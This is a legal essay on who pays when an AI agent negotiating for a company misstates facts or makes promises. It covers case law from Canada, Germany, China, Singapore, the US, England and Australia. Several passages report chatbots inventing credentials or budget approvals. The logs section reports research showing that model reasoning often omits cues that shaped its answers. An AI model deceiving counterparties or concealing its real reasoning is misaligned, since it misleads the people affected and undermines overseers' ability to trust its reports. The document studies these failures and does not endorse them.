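The ruling has little weight as precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline relied on contract terms that it failed to produce. Five days after the ruling, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis in a mailing-list post, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. More importantly for failed negotiations, Moffatt had bought tickets. The relationship between an airline and its passenger made it easy to find a duty of care. Two businesses that are still bargaining have no such relationship yet.

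### Rulings in Germany and China

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, examined the question more thoroughly when it ruled against Aesthetify on May 12, 2026. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case, has published the judgment. When someone asked the company's website chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said they were and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had that qualification. The chatbot later gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

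Aesthetify said that another firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on text from Aesthetify's website, which contained no such claim. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision was behind its answers. The court replied that Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. As evidence, the court noted that the false answers stopped after Aesthetify responded to the complaint by having the chatbot reprogrammed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, with a filter that blocked the word. The court therefore treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct.

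Because the association wanted an injunction under the law against unfair competition, it didn't have to prove that Aesthetify was at fault or that any patient had lost money. The judges also ordered the company to pay €260 for the warning letter. A patient who wanted damages under the same law would have to show intent or negligence. The judges nevertheless explained why Aesthetify would have failed a test of reasonable care. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, it should have been obvious that a chatbot might invent an answer, and the company could easily have prevented this before launch. The judges did not decide whether a user who provokes a false answer with a leading question should be treated differently.

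That reasoning can also apply to the pump maker. Any supplier is likely to ask a purchasing agent whether it has a budget, so a careful deployer would test how the agent answers when it doesn't know. A more unusual error, such as an invented flood at the factory, would be harder to foresee. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

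DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may signal a trend toward holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. It found no similar American decision as of June 2026. "Strictly liable" describes the practical result better than the reasoning, since Rivers required negligence. Both companies had also made little effort to check an answer customers were likely to want, so the rulings are weak evidence of how a court would treat a deployer that had checked.

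A Chinese case had a different outcome. According to Sixth Tone, a man surnamed Liang was using an AI system to look up a university in June 2025 when the system invented a campus. It insisted that the campus existed, then told him that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* notes that neither side appealed. CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* explains that the court required proof of fault and concrete damage. Liang had sued the system's developer, which supplied him with a general source of information. A deployer can far more easily check what its agent says about its own budget, so the ruling does little to help the pump maker.

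### Whose knowledge makes a statement fraudulent?

Fraud depends partly on what the speaker believed, so the law of fraud cannot ignore what an AI agent "meant", although contract law largely can. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, observes that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, and that autonomous AI systems challenge both. If the law does not recognize software as having beliefs, a court can find fraud only if a human was dishonest.

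The leading case on whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract, *Quoine v. B2C2*, concerns mistake rather than misrepresentation. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided it in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and the trading firm B2C2 used software programmed to offer the currency ether at a "deep price" of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, if it could find no useful prices on the exchange. In April 2017, a failure in Quoine's own systems emptied the exchange of ordinary offers. The exchange then automatically closed out some customers' positions and bought ether for them at B2C2's price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known, or should have known, of the mistake.

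No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Mr. Boonen, had known. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so a court could trace an output to the person who had chosen it and ask why. The judges asked whether he had programmed the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the trades stood.

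This approach is difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model. It made sense to ask Boonen about the number 10 because he had picked it, but nobody picked the words "The budget is approved". The developer trained a model on an enormous amount of text, somebody at the pump maker wrote instructions for it, and the same instructions could have produced a different sentence on another day. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, calls *Quoine* a relatively easy case because the programmer's knowledge could be checked against the program.

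The judges also held that knowledge at any time from the programming until the contract counts, including anything the person running the program learns in that period. Suppose two suppliers had already complained that the pump maker's agent had invented budget approvals, and the purchasing manager left it running because the approvals made suppliers work faster. Although he didn't write the message to the toolmaker and may never have seen it, a court could find that he didn't care whether such messages were true, which is enough for fraud. The case would be simpler if he had instructed the agent to claim an approved budget whenever a supplier hesitated.

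Most deployers know only that language models sometimes make things up. The Singapore judges said that knowing the type of mistake is enough, even if the programmer didn't foresee the exact one, but they also required an attempt to take advantage of the mistake. If courts applied the first idea to fraud without such a limit, almost everyone who used an AI agent to negotiate would risk being found dishonest. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similarly strict approach in July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce would find deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Knowing generally that models make errors therefore fits a negligence claim better. The taskforce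 noted that the careless act will often be a human decision about how to design, test or deploy the system. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the taskforce's statement isn't binding, though the firm expects it to be influential.

The toolmaker might argue that the pump maker committed fraud because its finance director knew that nobody had approved the budget and its agent wrote that somebody had. England's Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument about a human agent in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). An estate agent had made a false statement about a bungalow, believing it was true. The owner knew the truth but didn't know the agent had made the statement. The court refused to combine the two innocent states of mind into a dishonest one. The finance director is in the same position as the owner, unless he kept the agent uninformed so that it would mislead suppliers. In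 England, then, version A is probably a negligence case unless the toolmaker finds evidence of dishonesty in the pump maker's records.

### What can the logs prove?

Those records may be extensive. Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of evidence that people often group together as "a log of the agent's reasoning". A provenance record lists the agent's instructions, authority, tool use and commitments, with timestamps and signatures. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent did what it did. Hoffman thinks companies are making good progress toward producing good provenance records, but doubts that fidelity records exist for most of today's models.

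A lawyer would want to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it may leave out what determined the answer. Hoffman cites 2025 research in which the AI developer Anthropic planted cues that changed a model's answers, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cues only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but Hoffman warns that incentives can also push a model's reasoning out of the visible text. Asking the agent afterward is no more reliable, because it composes a new explanation each time, and those explanations may differ.

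The toolmaker can argue negligence without relying on the agent's own account of its reasons, because a negligence claim concerns the care that people took, and provenance records can contain good evidence of that. Suppose the records show that the agent looked up the budget, received the answer "pending" and wrote "approved" anyway. The toolmaker would then ask what testing the pump maker had done and why nobody reviewed such messages. If the finance system had wrongly returned "approved", whoever entered the data probably made the mistake. And if the agent had no access to the finance system at all, the toolmaker could object that the pump maker let it discuss budgets without any way of checking them.

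Experts can also run the agent again. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce expects experts to review an AI system's prompts and try different scenarios to learn how it arrived at an output. If the pump maker's agent invents an approval in 40 of 1,000 repeat runs, a court may well conclude that reasonable testing would have revealed the problem. The experiment would not show why the agent wrote that particular message to the toolmaker. It would also be of limited use if the developer had since changed or withdrawn the model.

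The deployer usually holds this evidence, or can get it from its supplier more easily than the counterparty can. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. A court could draw the same inference against a pump maker that kept no logs or refused to produce them.

Companies may try to settle by contract how prompts, logs and reasoning traces can be used. Hoffman sketches a clause that would stop the parties from using these records to interpret their agreement. The records could still be used to prove fraud or to decide whether an agent had authority. However, the clause would be part of the final contract, so it would not bind a toolmaker whose customer never signed one.

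## When must someone pay for a promise that never became a contract?

In version B, where the pump maker had approved the budget, the toolmaker can still base a claim on the agent's promise, "We will sign on Friday." Unlike in a misrepresentation claim, the toolmaker doesn't have to prove that anyone was dishonest or careless. The pump maker may have to pay for changing its mind even if it had intended to sign.

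American courts usually start from section 90 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). Section 90 makes a promise binding if the person making it should reasonably have expected the other side to act or hold back because of it, the other side did so, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise."

### What section 90 requires

The toolmaker must first show that the pump maker made a promise. The Restatement defines a promise as an outward sign of an intention to be bound that gives the other person good reason to believe a commitment has been made. As with contracts, the test is how a sensible recipient would have understood the message. "We will sign on Friday" is probably a promise, but "We expect to sign on Friday" probably isn't. A language model can easily write the first instead of the second, even if nobody at the pump maker has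 decided to commit the company.

The pump maker would have difficulty disputing the next element, foreseeable reliance, because its agent wrote "Please start." Without those words, the pump maker could argue that it expected the toolmaker to wait until Friday.

The toolmaker must also have acted because of the promise. If it had ordered €20,000 worth of steel before the message arrived, it couldn't include that steel in its claim. Deciding not to do something because of the promise also counts, so the job it turned down is relevant.

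Finally, the promise is binding only if enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice, so a judge can reject a claim that meets every other requirement. Section 90 also lets the judge limit the remedy "as justice requires". A court could hold the pump maker to its promise but award only the €80,000 the toolmaker spent, without the profit the toolmaker hoped to earn.

Promissory estoppel grew out of cases about gifts to charities and within families, which Pham (1994) describes in *The Waning of Promissory Estoppel*. In one, from 1898, Nebraska's highest court enforced a grandfather's promise of money because his granddaughter had quit work in reliance on it. When the first version of section 90 appeared in 1932, lawyers assumed that it covered only such gifts. The 1981 version added commercial examples and let courts limit the remedy. Many scholars then expected promissory estoppel to take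 over much of contract law, but Pham surveyed state-court decisions since 1981 and found that judges were severely restricting it.

### *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores*

The scholars' favorite example was *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 1965. Joseph Hoffman ran a bakery in Wautoma and wanted a franchise from Red Owl, a grocery chain. In May 1961 he told Edward Lukowitz, a Red Owl division manager, that he had about $18,000 and asked if this would get him into a bigger store. Lukowitz said it would be no problem.

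Lukowitz urged Hoffman to sell the small grocery store he had bought to gain experience, and Hoffman sold it just before the profitable tourist season. He put $1,000 down on a building lot in another town and later sold his bakery building. Meanwhile, the amount he had to raise seemed to keep growing, from $18,000 to $24,100, then $26,100 and finally $34,000. He gave up in February 1962 and sued.

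Red Owl argued that nothing its people had said was definite enough to be a promise. The two sides had never agreed on the design or cost of the store, the rent or the length of the franchise. The court held that a promise under section 90 need not be complete enough to be an offer, and it found Red Owl liable.

The court did not award Hoffman the profits of the store he never got. The jury had awarded him $20,000, including $16,735 for the sale of the grocery store, but the trial judge found no evidence for the $16,735. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that this part of the damages needed a new trial, and it limited Hoffman's recovery for the sale to his actual loss. The parties settled for $10,600, of which $4,000 went to his lawyers.

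The toolmaker would have a strong case if other courts had followed this decision, because the message it received was much more definite than Lukowitz's reassurance. But Scott says in *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores and the Myth of Precontractual Reliance* that they mostly haven't. Scott, who also co-wrote the study with Schwartz, read the full trial transcript and concluded that the two sides had misunderstood each other. Hoffman thought of the $18,000 as cash, including $7,500 he would borrow from his father-in-law, while Red Owl meant Hoffman's own money. By Red Owl's measure, his contribution rose only from $18,600 in the first financing plan to $22,500 in the last, and most of the other increases were loans he could repay if he didn't need the cash.

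Scott's account makes Red Owl look much less like a bully, but that alone doesn't defeat the claim, because section 90 doesn't require bad faith. His better objection is that Lukowitz never promised anything and was answering a question about capital while nearly everything else was unsettled. Each side in a negotiation is responsible for clearing up its own ambiguous words. AI agents are good at producing such friendly reassurances, and a counterparty that sells a business because an agent wrote "that shouldn't be a problem" would be in Hoffman's position, but without a jury as sympathetic as his.

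Scott also asks why Hoffman continued to rely on Lukowitz after September 1961, when he met the head-office staff who would decide on the financing. The toolmaker would face the same question if it had spoken to the pump maker's finance director and then again relied on what the agent said about money.

Scott cites 105 cases from 1999 to 2003, which he and Schwartz studied, to show what courts generally do. In 30 cases, the claimant had relied on negotiations that hadn't produced any agreement, and the courts denied liability in 87 percent of those. In the other 75, the parties had agreed on at least some important terms. The claimant lost in 27 of these, but in 36 the court held that there could already be a complete contract, and in 12 it found a binding duty to keep negotiating.

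These figures probably understate how often reliance leads to payment, because strong claims may settle before a judge rules on them. They still suggest that the toolmaker would do much better if it could show even an incomplete agreement.

### Agreements made on the way to a contract

American courts took their framework for such agreements from *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co*, decided by a federal judge in New York, Leval (1987). If the parties have settled everything they think they need to negotiate, including that they are bound, and only want a more formal document, they already have a full contract and either side can insist on performance. If the agent and the toolmaker had reached that point, signing on Friday would have been a formality and the toolmaker could claim its lost profit.

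In other cases the parties agree on the main terms and commit to negotiating the rest in good faith. Neither can demand the final deal, and the talks may still fail because of an honest disagreement. But neither may abandon the talks or insist on conditions that conflict with the agreed terms. This duty comes from the parties' own agreement, whereas civil-law systems impose duties of good faith on negotiators generally.

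In *Teachers*, the Tribune Company, which owned the New York *Daily News*, wanted to borrow $76 million in 1982 for 14 years at 15.25 percent. The lender, Teachers Insurance, sent a letter setting out the main terms and stating that a signed copy would create a "binding agreement". Tribune's outside lawyer advised against signing a letter with those words. But five other lenders had turned the company down, so its treasurer signed anyway and added that the deal needed the board's approval.

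Interest rates then fell sharply. Tribune refused to proceed unless the loan was conditional on a particular accounting treatment, which the letter didn't mention. Leval held that Tribune had committed to negotiating in good faith within the agreed terms. Needing board approval did not entitle it to withdraw just because the loan had become unattractive.

Leval also warned courts against trapping people in commitments they never intended. He described a strong presumption against a binding agreement when terms are still open and the parties expect further approvals and formal documents. He wrote that a company that doesn't want to be bound can easily protect itself by refusing words like "firm commitment". This works only if someone at the company reads the words first. Tribune's lawyer noticed the dangerous phrase, and the treasurer chose to take the risk. If a company lets an AI agent accept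 terms without review, the agent may agree to the same phrase before anyone has considered what it means.

The biotechnology company SIGA found that this can be very expensive. It was running out of money in 2006 when it negotiated with PharmAthene over a smallpox drug. They drew up a term sheet for a license, under which PharmAthene would pay up to $16 million in fees and milestone payments, plus royalties. The footer on each page read "Non Binding Terms". But their later contracts for a loan and a merger both required them to negotiate a license in line with the term sheet if the merger failed.

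The drug then did well in trials and attracted government money. SIGA ended the merger and demanded $40 million to $45 million up front and half the profits. Delaware's courts found that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith and that the companies would otherwise have reached an agreement. The state's Supreme Court held in 2013 that PharmAthene could therefore recover expectation damages, and in 2015 it upheld an award of $113 million. In *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene*, Seitz (2015) explained for the majority that PharmAthene had to prove with reasonable certainty that it had lost profits, but that the amount could be an estimate.

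According to Morris James' *Supreme Court Upholds Expectation Damages Award For Breach of A Preliminary Agreement*, the dissent objected that other jurisdictions award only reliance damages for breach of a preliminary agreement. Richter, Simmons and Weinstein (2016), in *Negotiation in Good Faith*, warned that the lower standard of proof made preliminary agreements riskier to sign. The law is also hard to predict. *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements* observes that the duty to negotiate in good faith has a reputation for confusion after decades of decisions.

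On the facts so far, the toolmaker has no such agreement. Suppose the pump maker's agent had exchanged a term sheet with the toolmaker and written, "We commit to finalizing the contract on these terms." Under Delaware's approach, if the pump maker then withdrew in bad faith and the parties would otherwise have signed, the toolmaker could ask for €280,000 to cover its expenses and lost profit.

PharmAthene had also won on promissory estoppel at trial, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2013. The companies had enforceable contracts covering the same promise, so the doctrine did not apply. Claimants often argue both contract and estoppel because they can't know which one the court will accept. In a recent case, one succeeded and the other failed.

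### *Collision v. Nokia*

Collision Communications, a small company run by Stan Fry and his son Jared, owned software that reduces interference between mobile-phone signals. Under a signed agreement, Nokia paid Collision $600,000 to test whether the software would work in Nokia's base stations, the equipment on cell towers. The trial succeeded. From early 2017 Collision worked on integrating the software into Nokia's product, while Jared Fry negotiated a larger deal with Nokia's Francisco Lopez Herrerias, known as Paco.

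Fry testified that he and Paco made the deal by phone on June 6, 2017. According to Fry, Paco said he had all the approvals he needed and offered $3 million for the integration work and $20 million for a license, and Fry accepted. Paco testified that he didn't recall the call, didn't have the approvals and never said he had them. Nokia later offered only $7 million for the license and canceled the project in November 2018.

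A jury found that the call had produced a contract. It also found for Collision on promissory estoppel and awarded $23 million. Judge Landya McCafferty of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire decided the remaining legal questions on June 18, 2026, in *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Nokia Solutions and Networks OY* (2026). Nokia argued that state law required a signed document because the contract couldn't be performed within a year. New Hampshire's Supreme Court had already advised that a perpetual software license can be performed within that time, so McCafferty entered judgment for Collision on the contract claim.

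McCafferty nevertheless rejected the estoppel claim. New Hampshire's Supreme Court had declined to say whether such a claim requires proof of injustice, but she predicted that it would require it, as most and perhaps all other states do. The parties had agreed that she would decide this element. The jury's verdict settled that Nokia had made a promise and that Collision had reasonably relied on it, but not whether justice required Nokia to pay $23 million. McCafferty's own findings on that question are much less favorable to Collision than the contract verdict. Her estoppel ruling will matter only if an appeal overturns that verdict.

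### The injustice factors, and an AI agent on the phone

The official comment to section 90 lists five factors for judging injustice. No court seems to have applied them to an AI agent's promise, but it is still possible to work out what might change if Nokia had used a voice agent instead of Paco to make the call, assuming the agent's words counted as Nokia's.

McCafferty first considered how reasonable Collision's reliance was. Two days after the call, Paco emailed the Frys that Nokia would pay nothing up front and made clear that Nokia hadn't yet committed to the $23 million. He and others kept mentioning further approvals. The Frys repeatedly wrote that they had no commitment, and Jared stated in a supplier questionnaire that Collision had no "live" contract with Nokia. The Frys were experienced businesspeople who knew from earlier deals that Nokia considered itself bound only once it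 had signed.

Contradictory emails would hurt Collision's claim just as much if an AI agent had sent them. A counterparty can't rely on the message it likes best and ignore the others, and software that answers hundreds of messages a day may well contradict itself more often than Paco did. But Paco's mentions of approvals warned Collision that someone above him would decide, and an agent that announced a decision without mentioning approvals would give no such warning. Collision's claim would also be stronger if Nokia had honored earlier phone deals, just as ten honored orders help a supplier who relies on the eleventh.

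The second factor is whether the reliance was definite and substantial compared with the remedy. Collision never delivered a finished product, and it had stopped marketing its software mainly because no other large manufacturer was likely to want it. That was too little to justify $23 million. Whether a person or a machine had called would hardly matter here, because the judge would compare the same work with the same sum. The amount claimed matters more, since the toolmaker's €80,000 in expenses may look modest if it demands €280,000 but not if it demands only the €80,000.

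The third factor was formality. Nokia had made its earlier promises in signed documents, but it made this one, if at all, in a phone call. A call from an AI agent would be no more formal, but the agent could follow it within seconds with a polished document bearing a logo and a reference number. A formal appearance is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a company has thought about its promise. McCafferty's approach avoids this problem because she looked at the steps Nokia had taken when it bound itself before.

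The fourth factor is whether the circumstances served the purposes a signed document normally serves, one of which is to provide evidence. Fry's notes of the call didn't include the promises he later sued on. He wrote that Paco needed more sign-offs, "up to almost CEO level", and that he wasn't sure what Paco had meant by saying that support for the $20 million had "passed". A recording of an AI agent's call would settle what each side said, so a claimant who had received a real promise would be better off on this point than Collision was.

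Unlike a recording, a document also separates firm promises from tentative ones. Even a perfect transcript doesn't turn exploratory talk into a commitment, and McCafferty thought the promises resembled exploratory talk more than the formal commitments Nokia had made before.

Formalities can also make people pause before they commit. McCafferty didn't find this cautionary function helpful in the case before her, but it would deserve more attention if software had made the promise. When an agent commits a company in the middle of a call, nobody at the company has a chance to reconsider. Nokia could argue that a court should hesitate to enforce a promise that no human had considered. Collision could answer that Nokia could have paused when it decided what the agent could offer. That answer is convincing if Nokia had let the agent make offers of this size, and less so if the agent had ignored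 a limit.

The last factor covers other policies, such as enforcing bargains and preventing unjust enrichment. Nokia never received the integrated product or the license it was supposed to pay for, so McCafferty thought $23 million would be a windfall. She rejected the argument that Nokia had gained by keeping the software from its competitors, because Paco had told the Frys in writing that he understood they might be working on other projects. An AI agent could affect this factor if it obtained something valuable from Collision before the deal collapsed, such as a working copy of the software.

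McCafferty decided only whether justice required the full $23 million. Collision hadn't asked for a smaller sum as an alternative, so she treated that argument as waived and didn't consider whether Nokia should pay for some of the work. She could have measured a smaller award under *Jackson v. Morse* (2005), in which the New Hampshire Supreme Court limited recovery on a vague promise to the expenses the claimant had reasonably incurred in relying on it. Even then, Collision might not have gained much, because it had started the integration work months before the call and would have had to separate the later costs. The toolmaker, which started only after the agent's message, should ask for its €80,000 even if it also asks for more.

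### England and Australia

An English court would probably not weigh such factors, because promissory estoppel in England generally works only as a defense. The doctrine began with people who already had a contract, such as a landlord who agrees to accept less rent and later demands the full amount. The tenant can hold the landlord to the promise, but someone with no other claim can't use the doctrine to create one.

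The leading case is *Combe v Combe* (1951). A husband promised his wife £100 a year when they divorced but never paid. She hadn't asked a court for maintenance, and she sued him on the promise. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim because she had given nothing in exchange for it. Lord Justice Denning said that an estoppel could be part of a claim but not a claim in itself. Otherwise, anyone could enforce a promise by relying on it without giving anything in exchange, and contract law would lose much of its point. English law enforces promises of rights in land more readily, but that doesn't help the toolmaker, who was promised a contract for tools.

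Australia's highest court faced the same objection in *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd v Maher* (Mason, Wilson and colleagues, 1988) and reached the opposite result. Waltons, a retailer, wanted to lease a new store in Nowra. The owners, the Mahers, were to demolish an old building and put up a new one to Waltons' specifications. In November 1983 the Mahers' solicitor warned that they had to finalize the agreement within a day or two, or they wouldn't be able to get labor and supplies. Waltons' solicitors sent revised documents and wrote that they would let the Mahers know the next day if Waltons objected to any of the changes.

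The Mahers heard nothing. They signed and returned the documents, then began tearing down a newer part of the building that they had wanted to keep until the deal was safe. Waltons learned of the demolition in December, while it was reconsidering its business plans. After its solicitor confirmed that it wasn't yet bound, Waltons told him to "go slow". He didn't reply until late January, when the new building was about 40 percent complete and Waltons was no longer interested.

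The court made Waltons pay damages as if there had been a binding agreement for a lease. Mason and Wilson found that the Mahers had never believed they had a finished contract, but had reasonably assumed that Waltons' signature was a formality. Waltons knew that the Mahers were spending money on that assumption, and its silence encouraged them.

Later Australian judges have been more cautious. *Can Promissory Estoppel be an Independent Source of Rights* (Silink) cites a judge who was still unsure whether promissory estoppel is an independent claim. *Giumelli v Giumelli* (Gleeson, McHugh and colleagues, 1999) quotes Justice Brennan's view that the remedy exists "to prevent unconscionable conduct", which need not mean giving claimants everything they expected. The words also have to be reasonably clear. CommBar Matters' *Equitable estoppel* describes a 2016 case in which a landlord had told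 two restaurant tenants, whose new five-year leases required a major refurbishment, that they "would be looked after at renewal time". The High Court held that this assurance created no estoppel.

The toolmaker's message is clearer than that, but *Waltons* depended heavily on what the retailer knew. Suppose in version B the toolmaker writes to the agent on Monday that it has started cutting steel, and the agent replies "Great news!" Management dropped the project that morning, but the agent doesn't know that, and the managers don't know about the steel. A court could reasonably treat a message to the agent as notice to the pump maker, which chose to receive its suppliers' messages that way. But it is harder to call the pump maker's silence unconscionable if no human there knew the toolmaker was still working. Once a manager has read the exchange and let the toolmaker carry on, the case looks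 very much like *Waltons*.

### Payment for requested work

A party that can't enforce a promise may still be able to claim a reasonable price for work it did at the other side's request. This is a claim in restitution, and English courts allow it in some cases where they would reject promissory estoppel.

In the English case *William Lacey v Davis* (1957), the owner of a war-damaged building led a builder to believe that it would get the rebuilding contract. At the owner's request, the builder prepared further estimates, which the owner used in negotiating compensation from the government. The owner then sold the building. The judge called the builder's original bid a "gamble" and held that the builder had to bear its cost, but that the owner had to pay for the extra work because it went beyond what a bidder normally does for free.

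*British Steel v Cleveland Bridge* (1984) is even closer to the toolmaker's case. Cleveland Bridge needed steel parts for a building in Saudi Arabia and sent British Steel a letter asking it to start immediately while they prepared a contract. British Steel made and delivered the parts, but the two sides never agreed on important terms. The judge held that there was no contract and ordered Cleveland Bridge to pay a reasonable sum, about £230,000. Cleveland Bridge also lost its larger claim for late delivery, because without a contract British Steel had no obligation to deliver by a particular date.

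A claim for the value of services can succeed even when an estoppel claim on the same facts fails. In *Cobbe v Yeoman's Row* (2008), a developer spent a lot of time and money getting planning permission for a London property after its owner had agreed orally to sell it to him. She then demanded a much higher price. The House of Lords rejected his claim to a share of the property's increased value because he knew the agreement wasn't legally binding, but it let him recover the value of his services. An express statement that talks are "subject to contract" can make even that recovery harder.

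American courts also award restitution, but Scott finds that these claims rarely succeed in failed negotiations unless the defendant specifically and wrongfully induced the benefit. In *Collision*, McCafferty held that restitution required a benefit that would be unconscionable for Nokia to keep, and found none.

The toolmaker's prototype is an easier case because the pump maker can either return it or pay the €12,000 it is worth. If the pump maker's staff keep using it after they learn there will be no contract, it hardly matters whether the agent had authority to ask for it. The other €68,000 went into work that the pump maker never received. To recover that money, the toolmaker would have to persuade a court that "Please start" was the pump maker's own request, and that a company that asks for work should pay for it even if it receives nothing.

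## When is it wrong to walk away from a negotiation?

In 1861 the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering discussed a buyer who mistakenly writes 100 pounds instead of ten when ordering goods. A common-law court would generally hold the buyer to what he wrote. Kessler and Fine (1964) explain in *Culpa in Contrahendo, Bargaining in Good Faith, and Freedom of Contract* that German lawyers of the time thought a contract required a real meeting of minds. The buyer had never wanted 100 pounds, so there was no contract, and the seller couldn't even recover the cost of transporting the rejected goods.

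Jhering argued that a buyer who carelessly creates the appearance of a binding order is at fault, and he called this carelessness *culpa in contrahendo*. In his view, the buyer should compensate the seller for what the seller lost by believing in the contract, but not for the profit the sale would have made. Fuller and Perdue gave American lawyers the vocabulary of "reliance loss" for this 75 years later.

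Jhering was mostly concerned with contracts that somebody wrongly thought existed, but the toolmaker knew it didn't have a contract yet. German courts took several more decades to decide that a party in its position could also deserve compensation.

### How German courts came to protect disappointed negotiators

*Reliance, Promissory Estoppel and Culpa in Contrahendo* (Kühne, 1990) traces the change through the decisions of Germany's highest civil courts. In a 1909 case, a buyer had agreed on a price of 190,000 marks for two pieces of land but wanted the seller to get a mortgage extended first. When she warned him that this would be expensive, he answered, "When I tell you I'll buy the land, I'll do it." She paid for the extension, and he then refused to sign. The court dismissed her claim because he had neither deceived her nor meant to harm her, and the toolmaker would also have lost in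 1909.

The judges had a practical reason to look beyond tort law. German tort law generally gives no remedy for purely financial loss caused by negligence. It also lets an employer escape liability for an employee's wrong by showing that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. *Culpa in Contrahendo* (von Hein, 2012) describes how the court got around this defense in 1911, after a roll of linoleum fell on a customer in a shop. The court treated the shop and the customer as already being in a contract-like relationship, which made the shop liable for its employee's carelessness.

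In 1934 the court applied similar reasoning to money lost in negotiations. A company owed a newsprint supplier more than 60,000 marks. Its manager promised security for the debt and transferred a mortgage that didn't exist. The supplier then delivered another 47,000 marks' worth of paper. The promise was too vague to enforce, but the court awarded damages. It held that a party is liable if it negligently raises an unfounded hope of a contract and the other side foreseeably spends money because of it.

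A 1969 decision went further, holding that a party could owe damages for breaking off late in negotiations without a valid reason, even if nobody was careless at the start. In BGH (1975), Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a company that refused to grant a license its director had promised. A party that breaks off without good reason may be liable if its conduct had "raised or maintained the expectation that a contract was certain to be concluded."

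Version A of the toolmaker's case resembles the newsprint case, because the pump maker's agent raised a hope that had no basis. In version B the hope was justified when the agent raised it, so the toolmaker would have to rely on the rule about breaking off without a good reason.

### The claim step by step

The German legislature wrote *culpa in contrahendo* into the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) in 2002. Under section 311(2), opening contractual negotiations is enough to create a legal relationship. Section 241(2) can oblige each party to have regard for the other's rights and interests, and section 280(1) gives a right to compensation when a party violates such a duty. *Überblick zur culpa in contrahendo (cic)* (Bezzenberger, 2004), a law professor's checklist for students, divides the question of breach into three parts: what kind of duty it was, what the party should have done,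 and what it did.

In version A, the pump maker should have told the toolmaker that the budget was still awaiting approval, or said nothing about it. Instead, its agent falsely said the budget had been approved. Unlike a claimant in an English negligence case, the toolmaker doesn't have to prove that the pump maker was careless, because section 280(1) requires the pump maker to show that it wasn't responsible for the breach.

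In version B, the toolmaker must show that the contract looked certain and that the pump maker had no good reason to withdraw. Kühne emphasizes that the pump maker still has no duty to sign the contract. It may, however, have to pay for the toolmaker's wasted work.

What counts as a good reason is less clear. Austrian law closely follows the German model. In OGH (1991), Austria's Supreme Court reasoned that trust in a future contract can't bind a party more tightly than a preliminary contract would. A party may therefore withdraw if something happens that would have let it out of a finished contract, or even if only its own purpose for the deal has disappeared. If the pump maker needed the tools for one customer and that customer went bankrupt, an Austrian court might well excuse the withdrawal. A manager who had simply lost enthusiasm would have a weaker defense.

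German courts are more reluctant to award damages for withdrawing from negotiations when the contract requires a notary, as a sale of land does. Someone who faces a large bill for withdrawing may feel forced to sign, which would defeat the purpose of requiring a notary, so the courts generally demand an intentional breach of duty. A contract for production tools needs no notary, so this stricter test does not apply to it.

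The toolmaker can also lose part of its claim through its own fault. Under section 254, that includes failing to warn the other party of an unusually high loss which that party couldn't have foreseen. If "Please start" would lead the toolmaker to spend €800,000 on a rare alloy instead of an ordinary €80,000, it should tell the agent before ordering the metal.

### When the agent commits its deployer by mistake

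The German law firm Härting considers a modern equivalent of Jhering's slip of the pen, in which an AI agent orders 1,000 units instead of 100. The firm thinks the deployer could probably withdraw if the agent failed to declare what the deployer wanted, by analogy with an error in transmission. The deployer would have no such right merely because it disliked the agent's wording. The firm also thinks withdrawal is conceivable if the agent's declaration was outside the limits the deployer had set.

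Under section 122, a deployer that cancels its declaration for mistake must compensate the other side for harm suffered "as a result of having relied on the validity of the declaration" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). The deployer must pay even if it was careful, a stricter rule than Jhering proposed. It must also cancel promptly once it discovers the mistake.

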